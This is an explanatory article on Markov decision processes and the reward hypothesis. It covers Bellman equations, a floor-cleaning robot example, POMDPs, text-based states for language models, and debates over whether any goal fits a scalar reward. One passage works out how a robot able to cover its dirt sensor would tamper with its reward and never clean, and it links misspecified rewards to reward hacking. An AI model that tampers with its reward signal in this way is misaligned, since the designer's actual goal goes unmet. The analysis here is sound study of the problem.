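# The Markov decision process in reinforcement learning and the assumption of a fixed, correct reward function

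## The Markov decision process and the assumptions it makes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of choices. Each choice affects the reward the agent receives now and the situation it faces next. Economists and control engineers use the same model, though the engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

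Every MDP contains a reward function, which specifies how much each step is worth. People usually treat this function as given, like the rules of a game. They assume that it is correct, that it stays the same, and that the agent cannot alter it. These are strong assumptions to make about a goal that a person has in mind. Some are conditions of the theorems, while others are only habits of the people who apply the theorems.

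### The four parts

An MDP has four parts:

- S, the set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T, the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the number the agent earns for taking action a in state s.

A Markov decision process divides time into discrete steps. At each step, the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state.

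Definitions vary slightly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a review, uses these four parts and introduces discounting afterwards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) includes a discount factor and a starting state in the definition. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well, R(s, a, s′). Averaging that function over the possible next states gives R(s, a), so the choice doesn't change the agent's expected reward. Removing R leaves a controlled Markov process, which fully describes how the world responds to each action but contains nothing that makes one outcome better than another.

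The name, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, refers to a restriction on T and R, which may depend on the current state and action but on nothing earlier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this Markov property the defining restriction of the model, because it makes the state a sufficient summary of the past. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an assumption about how the modeller represents the state, so the same floor, market or patient may be Markov under one description and not under another.

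### Return, discounting and value

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A policy and a starting state together produce a stream of rewards, and the return from time t onward is the discounted sum of that stream:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives it two roles. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives early rewards more weight than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the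 interaction stops at the next step, so γ = 0.9 describes an interaction that lasts about ten steps on average.

Murphy leaves the choice of both γ and the reward function to the designer (the person or organisation whose goal the agent is meant to serve). The designer therefore uses both to specify the goal, and changing either can change which behaviour counts as best. Discounting is also optional. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* describes an alternative in which the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run.

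The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

A related quantity, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The economics survey illustrates the difference with chess, where V scores a position under a fixed way of playing and Q scores the position together with the next move.

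The return has a simple recursive structure, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For a policy that picks one definite action π(s) in each state, it reads

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′).

For the best achievable values, V⋆, a maximum over actions replaces the policy's choice:

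V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ].

Each state has one such equation. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the system has exactly one solution, and at least one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Value iteration finds the solution by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge.

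### From machine maintenance to learning agents

The model comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman's work on planning in the 1950s. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described a theory for "multi-stage decision processes", in which a system has a state and someone must make decisions about it at certain times. Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, studied the recurrence

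f_N(i) = max_q [ b_i(q) + Σⱼ a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j) ].

Bellman's symbols differ from today's, but the structure is the same. The best total over N stages from state i is the maximum, over decisions q, of the immediate payoff b plus the best total over the remaining N − 1 stages, averaged over the states the decision may lead to. The equation has no discount factor. Bellman proved that, if the transitions link all the states into one system, the total grows in proportion to N at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. The average-reward version of the problem maximizes this rate.

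Bellman's application was a machine that produces items. At each stage it may produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. The operator can keep producing, inspect one of several possible sources of trouble, repair it or replace parts. Inspections, defective items and breakdowns all have a cost, and the operator wants the policy with the lowest expected cost per item. Bellman defined the state as a list of numbers, one for each source of trouble, recording how many items the machine had produced since that source was last inspected. He included the age of the parts in the state because it affected what would happen next.

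The reward raised no difficulty in this setting because a factory already counts its costs in money, costs from different stages add up, and the machine cannot influence the accounts.

Reinforcement learning adopted the MDP, but its agent usually starts without knowing T or R and has to learn from experience. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) say the field adopted the MDP because it brought established results, including the guarantee that an optimal policy exists and that dynamic programming (Bellman's stage-by-stage method) can find it. They observe that most research in the field now begins by framing its question around MDPs. They also say the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment but not of the agent.

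### A robot and a floor

In a small example, a robot looks after a floor that is either Dirty or Clean. When the floor is Dirty, the robot can clean it or wait. Cleaning earns a reward of −1 for the effort and makes the floor Clean, while waiting earns 0 and leaves it Dirty. When the floor is Clean, the robot can only wait, which earns +1. The floor then stays Clean with probability 0.9 and becomes Dirty with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

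Suppose the robot cleans whenever the floor is Dirty. The Bellman equations are then

V(Clean) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(Clean) + 0.1 V(Dirty)]

V(Dirty) = −1 + 0.9 V(Clean).

Putting the lower equation into the upper one gives V(Clean) = 0.91 + 0.891 V(Clean), so V(Clean) = 0.91 / 0.109 ≈ 8.35, and V(Dirty) ≈ 6.51.

If the robot waits one step in the Dirty state and then returns to the cleaning policy, the value is 0 + 0.9 × 6.51 ≈ 5.86. Cleaning immediately is worth 6.51, so cleaning is optimal. A robot that never cleans does worse from both states, with values of 5.26 for Clean and 0 for Dirty.

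Value iteration reaches the same answer from a starting guess of zero for both states.

| Round | Value of Clean | Value of Dirty | Best action in Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | wait |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.00 | wait |
| 3 | 2.47 | 0.63 | clean |
| 10 | 5.53 | 3.70 | clean |
| 50 | 8.31 | 6.47 | clean |
| limit | 8.35 | 6.51 | clean |

The row for round k gives the best values for a robot with only k steps left. With one or two steps left, cleaning loses more reward than the clean floor will earn back, so cleaning is worthwhile only with three or more steps left. A low discount factor has a similar effect. If γ is below about 0.53, the robot does best never to clean the floor, even though R is unchanged.

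### Six assumptions inside the calculation

The arithmetic above is correct, but whether we can use it to decide what a real robot should do depends on six further assumptions.

1. The state is Markov and the transition rule is stable. The calculation used the same 0.9 at every step, no matter how long the floor had been clean or who was at home.
2. One number per step can state the goal. The owner's wishes about dirt, effort and anything else that matters have to fit on a single scale, and the numbers have to add up over time.
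3. The number in the model is the right one. Even if some reward function expresses what the owner wants, it need not be the one with −1 for cleaning and +1 for a clean floor.
4. Someone hands the reward to the agent. The robot does not have to work out what its owner wants.
5. The reward function does not change. A clean floor is worth +1 today and in a year's time.
6. The agent cannot interfere with the reward. The robot can earn +1 from a clean floor and in no other way.

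The assumption that a single numerical reward can express the goal is easily confused with the assumption that the designer's reward function does so correctly. The first, in its general form, is the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines what conditions a goal must meet for that hypothesis to hold. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds, because the designer can choose the wrong reward function.

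### What the mathematics needs

The equations as written require the Markov property and a stable transition rule. The Bellman equation assigns a single value V(s′) to the next state, regardless of how or when the agent reaches it. If a floor that has been clean for a week is more likely to get dirty than one the robot has just cleaned, "Clean" covers two situations with different prospects, and no single value is right for both. The modeller can fix this as Bellman did for the ageing machine, by adding the time since the last cleaning to the state. Similarly, if the transition rule varies with the day of the week, the state must include the day. This remedy assumes that the agent can observe whatever the modeller adds, but in many problems it sees only part of the state, a condition known as partial observability.

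The theorems also assume that the reward is a single, bounded number, so that rewards can be summed and a maximum exists. The reward does not have to express anyone's goal. Even if R is filled with random digits, the Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, and there is a corresponding optimal policy.

The proofs therefore don't depend on the reward being correct. Suppose −1 accurately reflects how little the robot's owner minds the effort of cleaning, but the designer types −5. The best policy is now to leave the floor dirty forever, because cleaning would earn −5 and lead to a state worth 5.26, for a total of about −0.26 after discounting, while waiting earns 0. The best policy changes when the penalty for cleaning passes about 4.74. On either side of that figure, the solver returns a policy that is optimal for the reward it was given, and nothing in the output shows whether the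 designer wrote the right number. Murphy makes the general point that an agent may maximise a misspecified reward and still not do what the user wanted, which is the root of reward hacking.

More than one set of numbers can be "correct", because what matters is how the reward ranks behaviour. In the robot example, doubling every reward doubles every value, and adding 10 to every reward adds 100 to both values, but neither change affects what the robot does. Adding a constant is harmless there because the task never ends, but it can change the ranking in a task that ends when the agent succeeds. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a maze that receives −1 per step, so that it looks for the shortest way out. Adding 2 to each of those rewards gives the agent +1 for every step inside, which reverses the goal from leaving the maze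 to staying in it.

An MDP, the tuple (S, A, T, R), has only one reward function, R, which defines the task. Because the tuple contains nothing to compare R with, it cannot represent the possibility that R is wrong. The assumption that R is correct is therefore never stated as part of the formalism, which is probably the main reason it is so easy to overlook. Abel, Dabney and colleagues address this by adding a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and constructs a reward function to get the agent, Bob, to pursue it. They then ask separately what a task is and which signal can convey it.

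The assumption that someone hands over the reward is partly necessary. Value iteration requires the whole function R as an input. A learning agent can manage with less, because it needs only the individual rewards as they arrive. In temporal-difference learning, one of the basic methods, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and after every step adjusts it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

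The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step, and η is a small step size. If the robot begins with both estimates at zero, waits on a clean floor, receives +1 and finds the floor still clean, then with η = 0.1 its estimate for Clean rises to 0.1. This update doesn't use R or T. Something still has to produce the +1, but the method doesn't specify what. Textbooks are flexible about this. In Murphy's general picture of an agent in a large world, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal, while in his definition of the MDP the environment sends them.

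The equations use one reward function, R, throughout, but the formal requirement that it never change is rather weak in practice. If the owner's taste shifts between "likes a spotless floor" and "does not care" by a stable rule, the modeller can add the taste to the state and write a single reward function over the four combinations of floor and taste. The mathematics then works as before. But the modeller has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that the reward at each moment should depend on the owner's taste at that moment. If the robot's actions can change that taste, the robot may earn more reward by changing it.

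Interference with the reward is a similar case. In the formalism, R is a function that no action can alter. In a real robot, a physical process computes the reward, for instance through a dirt sensor and a few lines of code, and these are part of the world the robot acts in. Suppose we add an action, available in either state, that covers the sensor. It earns 0 on that step, and from then on the sensor reports a clean floor and the robot collects +1 at every step. An endless run of +1 at γ = 0.9 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so covering the sensor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The enlarged model is still a valid MDP, but under its optimal policy the robot never cleans. It waits while the floor is clean, earning +1 per step, and covers the sensor as soon as the floor gets dirty. The clean state is then worth 1.81 / 0.19 ≈ 9.53. Cleaning a dirty floor is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9.53 ≈ 7.57, less than the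 9 from covering the sensor, so the original robot cleaned because the designer had left that action out of the model.

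## What it takes for a state to be Markov

A designer chooses what goes into the state as well as which actions to model, and the Bellman equation holds only if the chosen state is Markov. Written out, the Markov property requires that

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₀, a₀, r₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

for every history that can occur. The left side predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action alone, while the right side uses everything that has happened so far. Abel and colleagues describe a Markov state as a bundle of information that predicts both the next reward and the next version of the same bundle. The part about the next version is easy to miss. A designer who adds a variable to the state to help predict the reward must then be able to predict that variable too.

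### A ball in a corridor

Suppose a ball rolls along a corridor of five cells, moving one cell per step and turning back at each end. An agent observes which cell the ball is in and earns +1 whenever it correctly names the next cell. From cell 3 the ball goes to cell 4 half the time and to cell 2 the other half, so an agent that knows only the position has to guess. An agent that also knows the ball was in cell 2 one step earlier can predict with certainty that it will go to cell 4. The history improves the prediction, so position alone is not a Markov state.

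Adding the direction to the state fixes this. (3, right) always leads to (4, right), and (4, right) always leads to (5, left), where the ball is about to turn back. A full trip up and down the corridor takes eight steps. With position alone, the agent can always predict the next cell at the two ends but is right only half the time elsewhere, so it earns an average of 5 out of a possible 8. With position and direction, it earns all 8. The ball moves the same way in both cases, so the apparent randomness comes from leaving direction out of the state.

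### Two repairs and their costs

Often the agent cannot observe the missing variable directly. It can instead use the whole history, meaning every observation and action so far, as its state. This state is Markov because it already includes everything the agent has observed and done. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) notes that the latest observation generally predicts less than the full history does, so an agent that cannot see the underlying state may need the history to act optimally.

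However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two actions and two possible observations, it quadruples at each step and reaches about a trillion after 20 steps. No history occurs twice in a single run, since each is longer than the last. An agent that stored a separate value for each history would therefore never reuse what it had learned earlier in that run.

The other repair replaces the history with a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. This requires a larger model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The underlying state is still Markov, but the agent receives only the observations. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

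b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The standard example is the tiger problem from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for a growl, and what it hears points to the correct door 85% of the time. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the rewards as 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening. The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so after a growl from the left the belief becomes

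0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so one growl is not enough to justify opening it. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7. A growl from the right would return the belief to 0.5. Only the difference between the number of growls from the left and from the right matters, so the roughly one million possible sequences of 20 growls produce 21 different beliefs. The agent can choose as well from the belief as from the full history.

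*Belief-State Engine* (2026) tests a language model as the agent in this problem. When the model received the exact belief at each turn, it found the prize in 95% of 40 episodes. Two comparison methods always opened a door on the first turn, based on a single reading, and found the prize in 80%. Their average return was negative because the penalty for meeting the tiger is much larger than the reward for finding the prize. The experiment is small, and the problem has only two hidden states.

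Beliefs are hard to compute in larger problems. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) notes that beliefs are continuous even when the number of states is finite, and that the agent must know the initial distribution to compute them. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) describes the exact update as intractable when the state space is large or continuous, so planners use approximations. The update also uses the transition and observation probabilities, and if the designer gets those wrong, the agent's belief will be wrong too. An agent that uses the history as its state doesn't need to know the initial distribution or these probabilities.

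### The state limits the reward

The choice of state also limits what the designer can reward. A Markov reward gives the same number to any two steps that have the same state, action and next state. Suppose the owner of the floor-cleaning robot wants it to clean only when nobody is asleep. If the state is just Clean or Dirty, cleaning at noon and cleaning at midnight must get the same reward, so the designer cannot write a reward that expresses the owner's wish.

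The two-state model may still be Markov. If sleepers have no effect on dirt, knowing about them does not improve predictions of the floor or the reward the designer wrote. A designer who checks only whether the state predicts well will find nothing wrong. The designer can fix the model by adding to the state whatever the goal depends on, which may include a memory of earlier events.

In a POMDP, the reward can depend on parts of the state that the agent does not observe. In the tiger problem, for example, the tiger's position determines the reward for opening a door, even though the agent has only a belief about that position. The reward still cannot depend on differences that the designer's model leaves out of the state.

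### Transition rules that drift

The Markov property also assumes one transition rule that holds throughout. Other learning agents are a common reason for it to change. If a second agent chooses its action a₂ by a policy π₂, the rule that the first agent faces is an average over those choices:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a, a₂)

Whenever the second agent changes its policy, T changes. Suppose a dog shares the robot's house and learns to run across the floor as soon as it is clean. Before the dog learned this, a clean floor had a 0.1 chance of getting dirty in one step. Once that chance rises above about 0.89, the robot's best policy is never to clean, although its reward function hasn't changed. The designer could make T fixed again by including in the state everything the dog has learned, but the robot cannot observe that.

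A world far too rich for an agent to represent will look unpredictably non-stationary to it, whatever the world's underlying laws are. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents that are meant to keep learning for as long as they run. They also object to the assumption that an agent can return to earlier situations, pointing out that readers can never go back to the state they were in before reading the paper. *Position* (2026) likewise holds that fixed rules and the ability to reset or revisit states are rare in deployed reinforcement learning.

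Bowling and Elelimy replace the MDP with a history process, which specifies the probability of the next observation given the entire history and the next action, and assumes little else. The agent sorts histories into categories called "states," which do not have to be Markov. Because the agent has no optimal policy to aim for, they judge it by how much more reward it would have earned in the situations it met if it had systematically changed its policy. They concede that this measure cannot rank two agents, since different agents meet different situations. They argue their case without measuring how much real environments drift, and the argument has little force for a board game, where the rules are fixed and the players can always start again.

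In the proposal, Bowling and Elelimy still assume that the goal meets the conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, so that a scalar reward for each action and observation can represent it. A designer can therefore give up the Markov state and keep the reward.

### Text as the state

When language models are trained by reinforcement learning, the state is usually the history. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward is zero until the model produces a token that ends the response, and then a reward function scores the whole response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the latest token alone would not be a Markov state, because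 in a sentence that has just reached "brown", that word does not carry enough of the history.

The Markov property holds here by construction, and the model allows almost any reward. The last state and action together contain the full prompt and response, so any score that a grader can compute from the text is a Markov reward. This argument does not cover goals that depend on something outside the text, such as whether the reader's code still works next month.

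Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this formulation makes the MDP degenerate. Because each transition only appends the chosen token, they say, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a context (the prompt), makes one choice (the entire response) and receives one reward. Their argument also relies on the way GRPO, a popular training algorithm, spreads the final score evenly over all the tokens in a response. On mathematics and arithmetic-puzzle benchmarks, they found that a form of supervised training on the model's own correct and incorrect answers performed about as well as GRPO. Their argument and results suggest that the step-by-step structure adds little when nothing from outside enters the text, a condition that no longer holds once a model calls tools and reads the results. They don't show that the state fails to be Markov.

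A state can be Markov and still be hard to learn from. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows this with a simulated combination lock that needs ten correct actions in a row and returns to the start after any mistake. A small neural network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. A network that received the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

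They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, on puzzles as hard as those in training.

| What the model received | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
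| Past boards and moves, plus current board | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |

The starting board and the moves together determine the current board, so all three inputs contain enough information to play perfectly. The differences come from how easily the models could use that information. Yuan and Xie did not let the models write out their reasoning, because models that could do so often tracked the board themselves. The gap may be much smaller for models that reason before they act.

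A drawback of reasoning in text is that it makes the state longer. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) notes that computation grows with the square of the length in models built on attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. It proposes a state of constant size instead. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still calls the usual formulation "a reasonable default, not a constraint".

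### Agents on the web and in a terminal

An agent that browses websites or types commands into a terminal must also handle text it did not write. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that such environments lack four things that MDP analysis needs: a state space, a mapping from observations to states, verified transitions, and a test for whether the task is finished.

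Their main argument is that a useful state depends on the goal. An agent needs to know what is in the shopping basket to check out, but not to summarise a web page. A set of states detailed enough for every goal keeps almost every history separate, and any coarser set suits only some goals. They conclude that without a fixed set of states, the transition function is undefined, and so are the values built on it. They reject the POMDP as a solution because its belief update already assumes the states and transitions whose existence is in question.

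Their alternative has the agent construct states as it works. Before acting, a language model states a condition that should become true, such as "the athlete's average pace is computed". It then chooses an action and checks the result against the condition. The condition becomes a state only if the result satisfies it. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, this method scored 59.2, against 47.9 for the best earlier method that needed no training. With a check that always passed, the score fell to 15.7. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, however, the check's verdict on whether the agent had reached the goal agreed with the correctness of the final answer only 60% of the time.

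Jeong and colleagues also prove that their states are Markov when combined with the remaining plan, but the proof assumes most of what has to be shown, namely that the environment's response depends on earlier events only through the state and the remaining plan. This assumption can fail, because an item that the agent put in a basket ten steps ago changes the total at checkout even if none of the agent's conditions mentions the basket.

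The obvious reply to this argument is that the history can always serve as the state. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for agents that browse, use tools and hold conversations. It defines the state as the task description followed by every action and observation so far. The transition function gives the probability of the next observation given this record, and each new observation is added to the end. Because the task description is part of the state, one state space can serve many goals. Hong and colleagues train agents this way and report substantial gains over earlier methods.

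Jeong and colleagues concede that applying a neural network to raw history "works empirically" and is the dominant approach, but they maintain that it yields nothing on which transitions, value or progress can be defined. This seems too strong for transitions and value, since both are well defined on histories once there is a reward. Their argument does show that these environments supply no compact state. Without one, an agent has to rely on its network to recognize when two different histories call for the same action.

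The reply is limited because, in practice, the record starts afresh with each task. If a website's layout changes between two tasks, the same recorded history can lead to different pages. The transition rule has then changed, even though the agent recorded everything it saw during each task.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a smaller state, made up of what the agent can currently access, such as the contents of a page or the output of a tool. If the page does not show that the agent has already booked a flight, a Markov reward on this state cannot penalise booking it again. Using the full history would solve that problem, but the designer would still not know how much to reward a booking or whether it was correct. The paper gives the example of a web form that appears to go through without any indication of whether the agent filled in each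 field correctly. The missing test for a finished task is partly a problem of this kind, because an agent can always end an episode by stopping, but something else has to judge whether it succeeded.

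## The claim that every goal can be written as a reward

After choosing a state, a designer still has to express the goal as a number. The reward hypothesis is the claim that this is always possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. Abel and colleagues credit the hypothesis jointly to Sutton and Michael Littman, who presented it in 2017. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that it is still only a hypothesis in the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto.

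The word "expected" makes the claim stronger than it may look, because it implies that a policy earning 10 half the time and 0 otherwise is exactly as good as one that always earns 5. The word "received" is ambiguous because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the agent might compute the reward from its own observations, or an outside observer might send it as an extra signal.

### The case for a single number

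An agent with several aims has to trade them off. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer scores these separately, a faster route that uses more energy scores better on punctuality and worse on energy use, and the taxi has no basis for choosing. A reward combines the scores into one number. If each minute saved adds 3 and each unit of energy used subtracts 2, then using five more units to save four minutes is worthwhile, because it adds 12 and subtracts 10. The designer can compare any two policies this way.

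Expressing a goal as a single number also makes it learnable. In his lecture slides, Sutton describes rewards as "goals in terms of experience" and presents them as part of a long, reluctant move in AI towards methods that are more grounded, learnable and scalable. An agent can predict its reward and check the prediction against what it receives, as temporal-difference learning does. An instruction such as "keep the house pleasant" must first be turned into an observation before the agent can check its progress against it.

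The hypothesis doesn't assume any particular method. An agent can pursue the same reward by planning, by trial and error or by following rules that someone else worked out. The hypothesis also doesn't assume that people pursue their goals well. Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices depart from the standard model of rationality, but Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it.

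### Two later claims about reward

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a different claim, about how intelligence arises. Researchers often give each ability its own objective, such as parsing sentences for language or segmenting objects for perception. The paper proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce behaviour that shows most, if not all, of the abilities researchers study. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food intake needs perception to find nuts and memory to find them again after burying them. In an interview with AIhub, Sutton accepted the summary that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting will become generally intelligent, calling it "not unfair".

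Either claim could be true without the other. Maximising food might produce a very intelligent squirrel even if nobody can write justice as a reward. Conversely, every goal might have a matching reward, but agents that start from scratch might take far too long to become intelligent by maximising it. The achievements of trained agents are therefore evidence about *Reward is enough*, but little evidence about the reward hypothesis.

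In "The Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from long streams of experience, with rewards that come from the environment instead of from "human prejudgement", according to the passage in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A grounded reward for a treatment plan, for example, would be a measurement of the patient afterwards rather than a person's rating of the plan before anyone has tried it. The personal essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* describes one of their examples, a health agent that observes whether its user's sleep has improved, and objects that an account centred on reward leaves out much of what people learn from one another through language.

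This objection is about how agents learn, and grounded rewards do not settle whether a reward can express every goal. A sleep tracker can measure that the user slept an hour longer, but someone still has to decide how to weigh that hour against feeling groggy in the morning.

### If a goal is a single policy

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by a goal. Suppose a goal is one deterministic policy, π⋆, that the designer wants the agent to follow. The designer can then write

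R(s, a) = +1 if a = π⋆(s), and −1 otherwise.

On this reading, the hypothesis is trivially true, because an agent that follows π⋆ earns +1 at every step, the most it can earn. In the floor-cleaning example with γ = 0.9, suppose π⋆ is the policy of cleaning whenever the floor is dirty. Following π⋆ has a value of 10 from either state, while never cleaning has a value of about 0.53 from a clean floor and −10 from a dirty one.

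A small exception arises when two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Such policies earn the same return, so no reward can make one strictly better than the other. Abel and colleagues give an example. The exception matters only if the designer cares what the agent would do in situations that cannot arise.

A more serious problem is that the designer must already know the right action in every state. Bowling and colleagues object that this leaves the agent almost nothing to compute beyond carrying out the policy or restating it in another form. The reward also contains none of the reasons for the policy. Once the dog has learned to run across clean floors, cleaning may no longer be worthwhile under the original reward, but the robot still earns reward for it under the one copied from π⋆.

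Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give another reason to distinguish goals from behaviour. In their example, a rat has one goal of getting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another of getting the same large cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals before planning a route.

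### If a goal is a ranking of policies

A goal can also be a policy order, a ranking of all policies from worse to better. Abel and colleagues motivate this reading with a textbook grid of twelve squares, one of them a wall. The agent starts in a corner and can end the episode by reaching a goal square or a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish between failing by staying at the start forever and failing by walking into the fire, but most designers would prefer the agent to stay at the start.

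Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose every move succeeds, the goal is five moves away, the fire is four moves away, and γ = 0.9. Reward A gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the fire and 0 otherwise. Reward B gives −0.1 for every step, including standing still, plus 1 for reaching the goal, with no extra penalty for the fire.

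| Behaviour | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shortest route to the goal | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Stay at the start forever | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Walk straight into the fire | −0.73 | −0.34 |

An agent that finds the optimal policy behaves the same way under both rewards. But if training ends before the agent discovers the goal, the better of the two remaining behaviours is to stay put under A and to walk into the fire under B, because that stops the penalty for each step. Partly for this reason, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare goals by their policy orders in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that when finding the optimum is infeasible, a reward that ranks policies correctly is more likely to be an effective training signal than one that gets only the best policy right.

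The hypothesis is now a substantive claim. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ (just over a million) deterministic policies, but a reward R(s, a) has only 40 values. The designer cannot change one policy's return without changing many others, and Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can produce some rankings of policies.

### If a goal is a preference over histories

Bowling and colleagues start from a designer's preferences over probability distributions of histories, defined without reference to the environment. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, at every history length from some point onwards, the designer likes the first policy's distribution of histories at least as much as the second's.

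This reading seems closest to the ordinary meaning of a goal. The robot's owner can prefer a clean floor and less effort both before and after the dog arrives. The dog changes which histories the robot can bring about, and so which policy is best, but not the owner's preferences. The agent must still find out which behaviour leads to the preferred histories. The hypothesis is substantive on this reading too, because a matching Markov reward exists only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

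### Goals that resist comparison

One of those axioms requires that, for any two outcomes, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether this is always appropriate. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

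Incomparability is different from indifference. If someone is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a free coffee to the breakfast should settle the choice, but if the two are incomparable, the coffee may make no difference. A reward function can represent indifference by giving both options the same number, but this can't represent incomparability, because any bonus, however small, would break the tie.

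A defender of the hypothesis can reply that an agent has to act, so its behaviour will settle the trade-off anyway. This is a good practical argument for choosing some number, but it does not show that the number expresses a judgement the designer already held, as the hypothesis would require.

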